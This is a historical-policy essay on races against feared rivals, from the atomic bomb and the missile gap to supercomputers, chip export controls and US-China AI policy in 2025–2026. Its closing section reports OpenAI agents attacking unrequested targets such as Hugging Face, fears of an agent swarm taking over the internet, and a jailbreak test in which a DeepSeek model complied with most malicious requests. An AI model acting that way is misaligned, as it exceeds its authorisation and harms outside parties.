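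Rotblat later listed the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of his colleagues had no moral doubts. He also remembered Groves remarking in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, although the historian Barton Bernstein has questioned this memory.

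Wellerstein describes a gradual shift in the bomb's purpose from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, which had no bomb. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was using the race to justify what the project had already done. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, adds that as the fear of Germany faded, many of the scientists began to fear what would happen after the war.

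In 1947 Einstein told *Newsweek* that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." But nobody could have told him this in 1939, because Germany didn't give up the idea of a crash programme until 1942. Emery-Xu and colleagues present the remark as a letter to Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. An official American study soon warned of a "missile gap", and in December the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in service between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

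The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the alarm. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. In June, a paper by CIA analysts accepted this as fact. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the forecasts of February 1960 with the agencies' later count of Soviet launchers.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
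|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Main forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The agencies could detect Soviet missile tests but knew almost nothing about deployment. Because the tests continued, the agencies assumed the Soviet Union would deploy the missile in large numbers. But Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better model, because the first was cumbersome and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long.

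There were clues that the Soviet missile force was smaller than feared. One panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 more missile tests by July 1959, but by August it had counted only 15. CIA analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no sign of such an effort. When intelligence agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites in 1960, they could confirm only the test range.

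But the estimators reasoned, much as Groves had, that a lack of evidence didn't prove a lack of missiles. The Air Force, which had the most to gain from a larger American missile and bomber force, insisted that the other agencies were missing the evidence. In August 1960 it predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy predicted 200. The August estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual services. Even the lowest forecast was more than twice the eventual number of Soviet launchers.

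These estimates were secret, but their conclusions reached the public debate, where both critics and defenders of the government used them. Air Force generals warned of a Soviet first strike, and influential senators supported them. One of these senators, John F. Kennedy, made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. CHISE's *Missile gap*, an online encyclopaedia entry, reports that historians debate whether he ignored the truth because the issue was so useful. Military Wiki adds that the CIA had told him in July about the conflicting estimates. But this briefing couldn't have revealed the truth, because every estimate was still far too high.

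In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space, and a December mission photographed a missile site. Better pictures followed in 1961. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who passed thousands of pages of documents to the West, described the missile gap as a hoax. That September a new estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. It forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, when the true figure was 91, but the Air Force still predicted about 250.

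### What the missile gap changed

The United States tried to launch an ICBM in June 1957, two months before the Soviet Union succeeded, so fear of a missile gap can't explain why it had a programme. That fear could still have made the programme faster and larger. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that it brought American ICBMs forward by about five years, but this estimate depends on a guess about what Congress would otherwise have funded.

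Daniel Ellsberg's time as an analyst at RAND is more direct evidence of how the fear affected people's work. He worked 70-hour weeks in his first summer there. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961 Ellsberg learned that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs and the United States about forty.

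The hurry also affected safety. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the American rush brought closer a time when a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. In the Soviet Union, a new missile exploded at the test range in October 1960, killing the commander of the country's missile forces and many others. Later Russian accounts say that engineers were repairing a fully fuelled rocket under pressure to launch before a national holiday. Haste probably contributed to the disaster, but it is unclear how much of the haste came from competition with America.

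The United States kept building after the correction and had 1,054 ICBMs by 1967. The correction was less reassuring than it may seem today, because American analysts also expected, in the September 1961 estimate, that Soviet numbers would begin to rise significantly once the new missile was ready, and they did. Both build-ups may also have had domestic causes. War on the Rocks describes three Cold War studies prompted by doubts that American and Soviet arms purchases were simply reactions to each other.

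Publicly denying the missile gap carried its own risk. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, made clear in a speech that the United States knew there was no gap. Khrushchev had announced the largest nuclear test in history four days before the speech, and it took place nine days after the speech. This timing undercuts the argument in *Are you really in a race?* that the speech humiliated Khrushchev and that the test was his response. The suggestion that the speech worsened relations before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is more plausible, though hard to check.

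### A ban that Moscow didn't trust

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed the country's stocks. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of these weapons. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet government believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed that they would cheat, so it cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, and much of its work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

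Soviet work on biological weapons began in the 1920s, so fear of American cheating cannot fully explain it. Accounts of that fear also differ. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Soviet biologists put performance before safety partly because the Americans might catch up, which suggests the biologists thought they were ahead.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a death toll of more than 100 and misdate the accident to 1982. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government continued the programme despite the accident. Many race models assume that a disaster harms both sides, but this one killed only Soviet citizens, so it gave the Americans no reason to slow down.

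The correct information had been public from the start, but Moscow didn't believe Nixon's announcement, and the convention provided no inspections that could have confirmed it. Soviet experts didn't tour American sites until December 1991. Ken Alibek, then a senior manager at Biopreparat, later wrote that the visit convinced him the Americans had no such programme, but that the official report still accused them of having one. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the Russian programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it is hard to attribute the end of the programme to better information.

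### Did the truth slow anyone down?

None of these programmes stopped when the belief behind it was corrected. Only one scientist left the atomic project because of the news about Germany, and by the time the satellite pictures came, the Air Force, Congress and missile manufacturers all had reasons to continue.

A smaller project did end when the fear behind it faded. In 1943 some leading American scientists worried that Germany might use waste from a nuclear reactor to poison Allied food supplies. They knew very little about the German programme, so they began theoretical work on the same kind of weapon, including which radioactive substances the body absorbs most readily. Further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try this, and the research stopped. Few people depended on the project, and it had no other purpose.

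The larger programmes might also have been easier to stop early. Ord thinks some scientists would have left the atomic project if they had heard in 1942 that Germany had abandoned its crash programme. But he adds that better information before 1942, while the two countries were at a similar stage, would probably have made the Americans hurry more.

Governments also underestimate their rivals. The historian Houghton notes that American experts thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, almost four years after the actual test. Ignoring every warning would also be a mistake. *Are you really in a race?* set out to find mistaken races, so its examples can't show how often fears about a rival are wrong.

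### Counting missiles from space

Satellites corrected the 1961 estimate of Soviet missiles and were then used to keep count of them. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, wrote in 1968 that American intelligence had been able to keep an accurate, up-to-date record of Soviet ICBM launchers since 1961. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their ICBM launchers. Each would check the other's compliance with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to monitor.

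This worked partly because launch sites were large and took a long time to build. In 1961 American analysts thought that 18 months would be fast for the Soviet Union to get a site ready, and that they would notice a major construction programme. A government that cheated would therefore probably have been caught before it gained many missiles. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint likewise depends on discovering a rival's progress soon after it is made.

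The Biological Weapons Convention dates from the same year but had no comparable check. Analysts can't tell from satellite images whether a laboratory is making vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union broadly kept to the missile limit, which the Americans could verify, but secretly broke the ban on biological weapons. This comparison supports the case for monitoring, but the two agreements also differed greatly in how much each side had to give up. The missile agreement let each side keep more than a thousand ICBMs, while the convention banned a whole class of weapons.

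Satellites alone did not bring restraint. Both countries built up their missile forces for a decade while observing each other by satellite. The 1972 agreement also depended on leaders who wanted a limit and on ideas about how to design one, many of which American scholars had worked out around 1961. Even then, the agreement froze launchers but not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile.

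### How far AI resembles these weapons

Large data centres are the part of an AI programme most like a launch site. They take a long time to build and use a lot of power, so outsiders can often find them. But a photograph of the building doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or running safety tests. Satellite images might therefore help to check whether a country is keeping to a limit on compute, but not whether it is being as careful as it promised.

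AI capabilities are also easier to exaggerate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a warning by AI expert Missy Cummings that a country could fake an advance and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that may not be achievable. Khrushchev bluffed about missiles in a similar way for about four years. A company that sells its models would find it harder to fake an advance, because customers and competitors can test them. Commercial releases should also correct false beliefs faster than wartime intelligence did. The Americans took more than two years to establish that Germany had dropped its crash programme.

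Governments were the only customers for atomic bombs and ICBMs, so they could have ended those programmes by withdrawing funding. Ord points out that technologies such as AI are not weapons, that companies may develop them, and that the world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote in 2022. Private customers give AI developers a reason to continue even if the foreign threat proves imaginary. Fear of a rival may therefore affect the pace of AI development less than it affected the atomic project, and correcting a false belief about China or the United States may do less to slow it.

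Rotblat had to leave without telling his colleagues that the reason for the project had disappeared. Employees of AI companies can usually resign publicly, and more than a thousand of them have signed a letter about slowing down. If governments took over frontier AI and ran it as a secret weapons programme, these employees could lose that freedom.

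## National computing programmes that answered a rival's

Secrecy contributed to fears of German bombs and Soviet missiles, but the foreign computing projects that alarmed Washington from the 1980s onwards were mostly public. Their builders announced them years ahead and usually entered the finished machine in an international ranking. If countries overreact to rivals mainly because they can't see what those rivals are doing, we would expect the United States to have reacted more calmly to these projects than to the earlier threats.

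### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry began a ten-year project called Fifth Generation Computer Systems. The project's engineers wanted to build computers with many processors working in parallel, and AI software to run on them. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, puts the budget at $500 million and notes that the ministry planned to do basic research, not develop commercial products. The ministry had also consulted Western experts, including Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University.

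Feigenbaum was looking for a way to revive AI in the United States, where military funding had shrunk in the 1970s because researchers had promised far more than they delivered. He had developed expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from specialists such as doctors and chemists, and the Japanese project drew loosely on his work. At a conference in Tokyo in 1981 he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American university departments at his own expense to warn of the threat from Japan.

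In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that Japan aimed to become the world's dominant industrial power by selling knowledge, and that America could end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted a large American project in reply. The hobbyist magazine *Creative Computing* carried the same warning in 1984, in an article about Japan's plan to package and sell knowledge as other nations sell energy.

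Garvey gives the budgets of the Japanese project and the government programmes that followed it.

| Programme | Paid for by | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan | $500 million over ten years |
| Strategic Computing | United States | $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey | United Kingdom | $500 million |
| ESPRIT | European Community | $1.5 billion over five years |

The three Western programmes together had six times the budget of the Japanese project they answered. Japan invited Britain to take part, but Britain set up the Alvey programme instead. Garvey writes that the size of the American budget inspired ESPRIT, so the American response to Japan gave European countries a reason to spend.

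Thirteen American companies founded a joint research firm, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). According to Multinational Monitor (1984), its research was to concentrate on the areas that Japan had targeted. Japan therefore influenced what American companies studied, and that influence is harder to dismiss as an excuse than a request for money would be.

### An old request with a new reason

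MCC and Strategic Computing were both under way before the book appeared, although Garvey presents them as responses that came within months of it. Computer companies had been discussing MCC since early 1982, and Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office of the US military's research agency DARPA, wrote the first proposal for Strategic Computing that September. The book may have helped to win support for both projects.

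According to *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme by Roland and Shiman (2002), Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years and justified this by competition with Japan. He warned that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. Japan had already overtaken American makers of memory chips within a decade, and Kahn called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

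Kahn also had a reason unrelated to Japan. He was convinced that computer science had been severely underfunded in the 1970s and that universities had more good researchers and ideas than they had money to support. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, described Kahn as the researchers' agent in Washington.

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, found companies unenthusiastic about the proposal. Influential members of Congress liked it but advised him to come back with something clear and hard-hitting. His superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, was especially worried about Japan's Fifth Generation programme and backed the plan. The summary of the published version, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), puts the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. It justifies the programme by military needs and recent technical advances, without mentioning Japan.

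Programme documents are poor evidence of what their writers believed. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Gwern recounts that the historians asked DARPA staff to name one programme document they could accept at face value, and the staff couldn't think of any.

Even without a Japanese project, Kahn would probably have asked for more money, but it is less likely that Congress would have approved as much, or as soon. Some Americans welcomed the threat. A paper from the period, which the Nautilus Institute (2012) later put online, suggests that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to advanced computing.

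### What the money bought

The feared Japanese project fell well short of its plans. Its developers had said they would build a machine with 1,000 parallel processors, but by October 1989 they had one with 64, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). An American scientist quoted in the article nevertheless credited them with pioneering some aspects of the technology. Japan's economy slumped soon afterwards, and no knowledge industry came to dominate the world.

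Strategic Computing didn't produce machine intelligence either. Gwern explains that the faster hardware arrived but the expert systems couldn't use it. DARPA had wanted systems with 30,000 rules, but researchers found they couldn't write and organise that many rules or extend them to sight and sound.

Other parts of the programme did better. DARPA's money helped prove that thousands of weak processors could work together, a design that became the basis of later supercomputers. It also supported a service that turned researchers' chip designs into working chips within two months, for a few hundred dollars each. A program for planning military transport reportedly saved more money during the 1991 Gulf War than all of Strategic Computing had cost. Fear of Japan therefore probably sped up American computing, though not the kind of AI the Japanese project was supposed to deliver.

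Sceptics had raised doubts early. In a 1983 review of *The Fifth Generation*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out that American researchers had made nearly the same claims 25 years earlier. Garvey writes that American computer scientists later called the Japanese project a failure but seldom judged their own projects by the same standard. One person at a Strategic Computing conference considered the programme "already a success" because "We've got the money."

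### The Earth Simulator

In March 2002 Japan switched on the Earth Simulator, a supercomputer for modelling the climate and the Earth's interior. It made about 36 trillion calculations a second, roughly five times as many as the fastest American machine. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist, called the shock to the United States "Computenik", after Sputnik.

Dongarra helps compile the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November. Operators submit their own results on a standard test, which involves solving a large set of linear equations. The list gives speeds in petaflops (a thousand trillion calculations a second) or, for the newest machines, exaflops (a thousand petaflops).

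In 2004 Congress passed a high-end computing law that authorised $165 million over three years for "leadership" systems, machines that are among the world's fastest and open to outside scientists. The Department of Energy had already chosen its Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee to lead the work. The programme lasted, and on the June 2026 list from TOP500 (2026), Oak Ridge's Frontier was third and Aurora, at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility in Illinois, was fourth.

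However, the Earth Simulator had little influence on the machine that overtook it, IBM's Blue Gene/L. IBM agreed in 2001, before the Japanese machine was running, to build Blue Gene/L with the Livermore weapons laboratory. It took first place in November 2004, before President George W. Bush signed the law. The United States would have regained the lead at about the same time even if the Earth Simulator had caused no alarm.

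Alarm over Japan's Earth Simulator helped bring about the civilian programme, but even there it helped people who already wanted larger machines. Clark writes in *China takes supercomputer crown from US for first time since 2017* that powerful Chinese and Japanese systems have regularly spurred the Department of Energy and other agencies to push for more funding. The timing is also odd for a considered response to a rival, because Japan had been working openly on the Earth Simulator since 1997 and the alarm came only when the machine topped the list.

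### China's machines and the American chip ban

China's Tianhe-1A, which used American processors, became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2010. President Barack Obama mentioned it in his January 2011 address to Congress, in which he called for a new "Sputnik moment". China's Tianhe-2, which also used American processors, took the lead in 2013.

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four centres linked to the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which American companies can't sell certain goods without a licence. The department cited work on nuclear explosives. The listing prevented Intel from supplying processors for a planned upgrade of Tianhe-2. The Chinese team designed its own, and by 2018 the machine was almost twice as fast.

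Chinese state media treat this as the start of a pattern. Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) calls the sanctions a "catalyst for innovation". That description fits the Tianhe-2 upgrade, but not Sunway TaihuLight, China's best-known domestically made machine of those years. TaihuLight took first place in June 2016 with Chinese processors, only 16 months after the ban. Such a machine takes years to design, and an earlier Sunway computer had already used Chinese processors in 2011.

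The TOP500 ranking would also have led an American official who looked at nothing else to overestimate what China could do with TaihuLight. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) compares several leading machines on a second test that more closely resembles real scientific work. On this test, TaihuLight reached 0.3 per cent of its theoretical top speed, while Japan's later Fugaku reached 2.8 per cent.

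In July 2015 President Obama set up the National Strategic Computing Initiative and ordered agencies to speed up work on an exascale computer, which would perform a billion billion calculations per second, about 100 times as many as large American machines at the time. The order provided no money, but a related research project later cost about $1.8 billion. American laboratories had been discussing exascale machines since 2007, so the idea did not come from China.

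China may have prompted the Department of Energy to bring forward its target for the first exascale machine. The department moved the date from 2023 to 2021 in late 2016, a few months after China's TaihuLight supercomputer appeared. But a new deadline can do little to speed up the work, as Aurora shows. The department had ordered Aurora from Intel in 2015 as a 180-petaflop machine for 2018. Intel abandoned the processor planned for it, and in 2017 the department turned Aurora into an exascale machine due in 2021. It did not pass one exaflop until May 2024, largely because Intel had trouble making the new chips. Frontier, which used another company's chips, had reached that speed in 2022.

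### Why China's fastest machines left the list

In November 2019 the TOP500 included 228 Chinese machines and 117 American ones, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Så bluffar USA om sina superdatorer* ("How the USA bluffs about its supercomputers", 2025). By November 2025 the Chinese total had fallen to 40. A year later it was 18, against 163 American machines, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). The total fell because China had stopped submitting its fastest machines and its older ones gradually dropped off the list, not because it had given up supercomputing.

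China stopped submitting supercomputers to the TOP500 list after further US blacklisting. Global Times' *Chinese supercomputer returns to the world's top spot, sending multiple signals* (2026) lists two rounds after 2015, one in 2019 against the makers of China's leading machines and one in 2021 against seven supercomputing organisations. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says the submissions ended around 2021. It also reports that Chinese researchers told Dongarra they were not allowed to submit, and that the purpose was to avoid American attention. Dongarra's account is second-hand, but the timing supports it.

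Outsiders learned about two hidden machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, from papers that Chinese scientists submitted for a computing prize. Elektroniktidningen puts both at about 1.3 exaflops and says OceanLight reached exascale speed by March 2021, more than a year before Frontier. The article is hostile to the TOP500, and neither machine went through the list's checks, but Dongarra himself has called their existence well known. Although the United States was the first country with an exascale computer on the list, it probably wasn't the first to have one.

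In June 2026 China returned with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that reached 2.198 exaflops, about 21 per cent faster than El Capitan, the American machine that had been first. Clark reports that Dongarra, on a visit to China, heard that the builders felt free to submit their results because they had received no government funding. That would be surprising for a computer in a national supercomputing centre. Tom's Hardware suggests another reason, that the machine uses Chinese parts throughout, so Washington has few supplies it could cut off. One analyst told Clark that he had expected China to have such a computer, but not to want the recognition.

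Publicity soon brought the attention that Chinese officials had apparently wanted to avoid. LineShine uses ordinary processors (CPUs) instead of the graphics chips that American rules restrict most tightly. In Clark's article on the new ranking, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California called this a loophole and urged stronger controls on CPUs.

Yet LineShine's TOP500 rank is weak evidence about the AI race. In *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking*, Liu (2026) quotes Andrew Rohl, head of Australia's national computing facility, who says the TOP500 is "not a good measure" of AI capability. The TOP500 tests very precise arithmetic, while AI models can use less precise numbers. On a lower-precision test, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. Many of the largest AI systems in private data centres are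 not entered in the ranking.

LineShine kept first place on the Top500 list of supercomputers in November 2026, and the rest of the top ten stayed the same. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that only 27 new machines joined the list, the fewest since it began in 1993. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the list's organisers think growth has moved to AI data centres. The Top500, the best public record of a rival's computers, therefore leaves out most of the computing power that now matters.

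Blacklisting may also make a later agreement on pacing harder to reach, because American sanctions gave China a reason to hide its progress, which would lengthen the delay before rivals learned of it. In this case the scientists wanted a prize and published their work, which shortened the delay, but a company training a secret AI model would not have that reason to publish.

### From Manhattan Project to Genesis Mission

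In November 2024, the US-China commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, which would be much larger than any of these supercomputer programmes. Two years later, private companies still build America's frontier models. The nearest thing to a national programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Clark describes it as combining the national laboratories' supercomputers with private companies' work to speed up AI and scientific research.

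The executive order describes a race for global technology dominance and compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The comparison is misleading about the mission's purpose, because the order mainly concerns using AI for science and doesn't set a goal of building AGI. The Department of Energy had proposed a similar programme in 2024, under President Joe Biden, so, as with Strategic Computing, officials had a plan before the White House gave it a grander justification.

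American descriptions of China's plans can be exaggerated too. Garvey writes that China's 2017 AI strategy explicitly aims at "world domination in AI by 2030", but the strategy's goal for that year is to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation. A competitor might well worry about such an ambitious goal, but it is not a plan to dominate or to build AGI first.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts more emphasis on computing power. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a larger supply of AI computing and a national network to share it. An industry ministry official said capacity had grown by 146 per cent in the year to September 2026. Chinese companies also need compute to serve their customers, so the growth can't all be a response to the United States.

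### Chip controls since 2022

A government can respond to a rival's programme by slowing it down as well as by speeding up its own. The United States had restricted sales to particular Chinese computing centres since 2015, and in October 2022 it introduced much broader controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised the 2022 rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which covers advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and goods for use in supercomputers. In November 2023 the bureau extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' branches abroad. This requirement was still in force in mid-2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

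Policy has changed repeatedly since then. In January 2025, days before Trump took office, the bureau issued a rule that would have given foreign buyers access to the most advanced American chips if they accepted safety and security conditions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). In May 2025 it said it would not enforce the new requirements. It then suspended a separate rule that had extended the blacklist to affiliates of listed companies. That suspension lasts a year, until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

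The United States loosened the controls again in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, case by case instead of refusing them by default. The conditions include enough supply for American buyers and independent testing of the chips. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the administration also delayed blacklisting the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. An interagency committee had approved blacklisting them the year before.

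Congress wanted tighter restrictions on China. By July, three measures against China had moved into the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The administration also tightened its rules in November. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because officials think chips are more likely to reach China through those countries.

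In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, says the new rule will help protect America's lead in the AI race. But the timing had more to do with a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just stepped down after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, said the controversy drove the new rule. According to Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tougher curbs on advanced AI chip exports*, lawmakers then pressed their colleagues to pass at least four bills on chip exports. The four it names were already before Congress when the scandal broke.

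Later in November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, the company where the businesswoman had worked. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Nvidia had by then reinstated Huang. China's computing power is the standing reason for the controls, but diplomacy and scandal better explain when they loosened and tightened.

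### China's answer to the controls

Dongarra believes that American limits on chips led China to invest in its own supercomputer technology. LineShine's timeline supports this view, since work on its hardware began in 2023, soon after the first broad controls. Dongarra is also a more independent source than Xinhua or Global Times, which both argue that the controls have made China stronger. If Chinese leaders fully believed that, they would have little reason to protest against each new restriction.

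China has also given up some energy efficiency for its independence. LineShine uses about 42 per cent more power than El Capitan to run 21 per cent faster. It is also less purely Chinese than state media claim, since its processors use an instruction set licensed from the British company Arm. Its builders haven't disclosed who made the chips or by what process, so outsiders can't tell how many more China could produce.

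According to Mediafax's *Cum a transformat China restricțiile SUA într-un avantaj*, the Chinese developer Zhipu said it had trained an earlier model entirely on Huawei chips, and Meituan said it was also developing models on Chinese hardware only. These are the companies' own claims, and both have an interest in appearing independent. Other Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. Reuters reports that during the Huang scandal they tried to rent more Nvidia computing power abroad because they expected tighter rules. The threat of a restriction can therefore make a rival hurry to secure computing power before the restriction takes effect.

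Over a few years, the controls probably slow Chinese AI, since developers must use worse chips or pay more for good ones. Over a longer period, they may give Chinese chipmakers the guaranteed customers they need to catch up. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Was safety ever at stake?

Most of these programmes involved no trade-off between safety and speed. If engineers rush a climate computer, it may arrive late, break down or waste money, but it won't cause a disaster. Some supercomputers, including El Capitan, serve nuclear weapons programmes. American scientists use them to check ageing warheads without test explosions, so a faster computer may even make the weapons safer to keep.

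Strategic Computing came closer to a real danger, because DARPA expected in its 1983 plan that defence against nuclear missiles would probably need "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, since people would react too slowly. The military's computers had already given false warnings. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning describes a display at a command post in Nebraska that wrongly showed two missiles heading for the United States in June 1980. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects articles from the mid-1980s on why unreliable software would be a serious problem for President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space.

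Fear of Japan helped to fund the automation of weapons, though it was not the reason for it. Japan's project was civilian, and the missiles that worried DARPA were Soviet. Kahn had wanted to fund research in general, but Cooper insisted on military uses because Congress would want to know what it was buying. Money that officials had first requested to compete with Japan's project therefore went partly into a robot vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a system for managing naval battles. The AI worked too poorly for commanders to depend on it, and the government never built the missile defence.

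These cases can't show whether a developer under pressure from a rival will skip tests on a dangerous system. They are better evidence of how rivalry affects the pace of development, but they may understate how much a rival could speed up AI today. Strategic Computing had $1 billion and a frightening competitor in Japan, but no amount of money could have made expert systems scale. Developers can now use extra chips to build more capable models fairly reliably, so a government that responded to China as Washington responded to Japan in 1983 would be much more likely to get the capabilities it funded.

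## What developers and governments said and did in 2025 and 2026

Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the releases made export controls "even more existentially important". He told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had thought for over a year that DeepSeek was probably China's most capable developer. Over the next two years, developers and officials drew very different lessons from the US-Chinese rivalry and didn't always act on them.

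### What Anthropic wanted a lead for

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 because the US government has closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. In the other, the US government does nothing and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

The paper argues that a close race would harm safety in both countries. Companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would give democracies "breathing room". This fits models of a single race, in which two rivals take the greatest risks when they can see that they are nearly level. But Anthropic wanted the breathing room for setting rules and norms. It did not propose that American developers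 use it to slow down, and it asked democracies to adopt AI faster.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down. In his first pacing essay, he gave two reasons, neither of them related to China. The first was that AI development had accelerated since the summer through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

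*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies try to prevent, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily. He therefore thinks American developers can slow down only by the amount of their lead. A country six months ahead can take six months in total for extra precautions before it has to match its rival's speed.

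That is why the same essay calls for both a slowdown and tougher export controls. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". He believes restricting chips and protecting companies' secrets could widen it over the next three to five years, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

An agreement with China would loosen the limit. According to Kumari, Amodei considers agreements ranging from a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI to a cap on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thinks a general limit on AI progress would be much harder to achieve, because the temptation to break it could be enormous. Any agreement would need strong verification, or would have to be modest enough that cheating brought no overwhelming military advantage. The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also supports the need for verification, because pacing fails in the model if cheating can stay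 hidden for too long.

However, the follower is allowed to catch up first in that model, because a follower adds no danger there, while Amodei wants the leader to move further ahead. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, thinks they are less careful than American ones, and its May paper gives some evidence. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures measure publication and ease of misuse, and are weaker evidence of how well Chinese developers would keep control of a far more powerful system.

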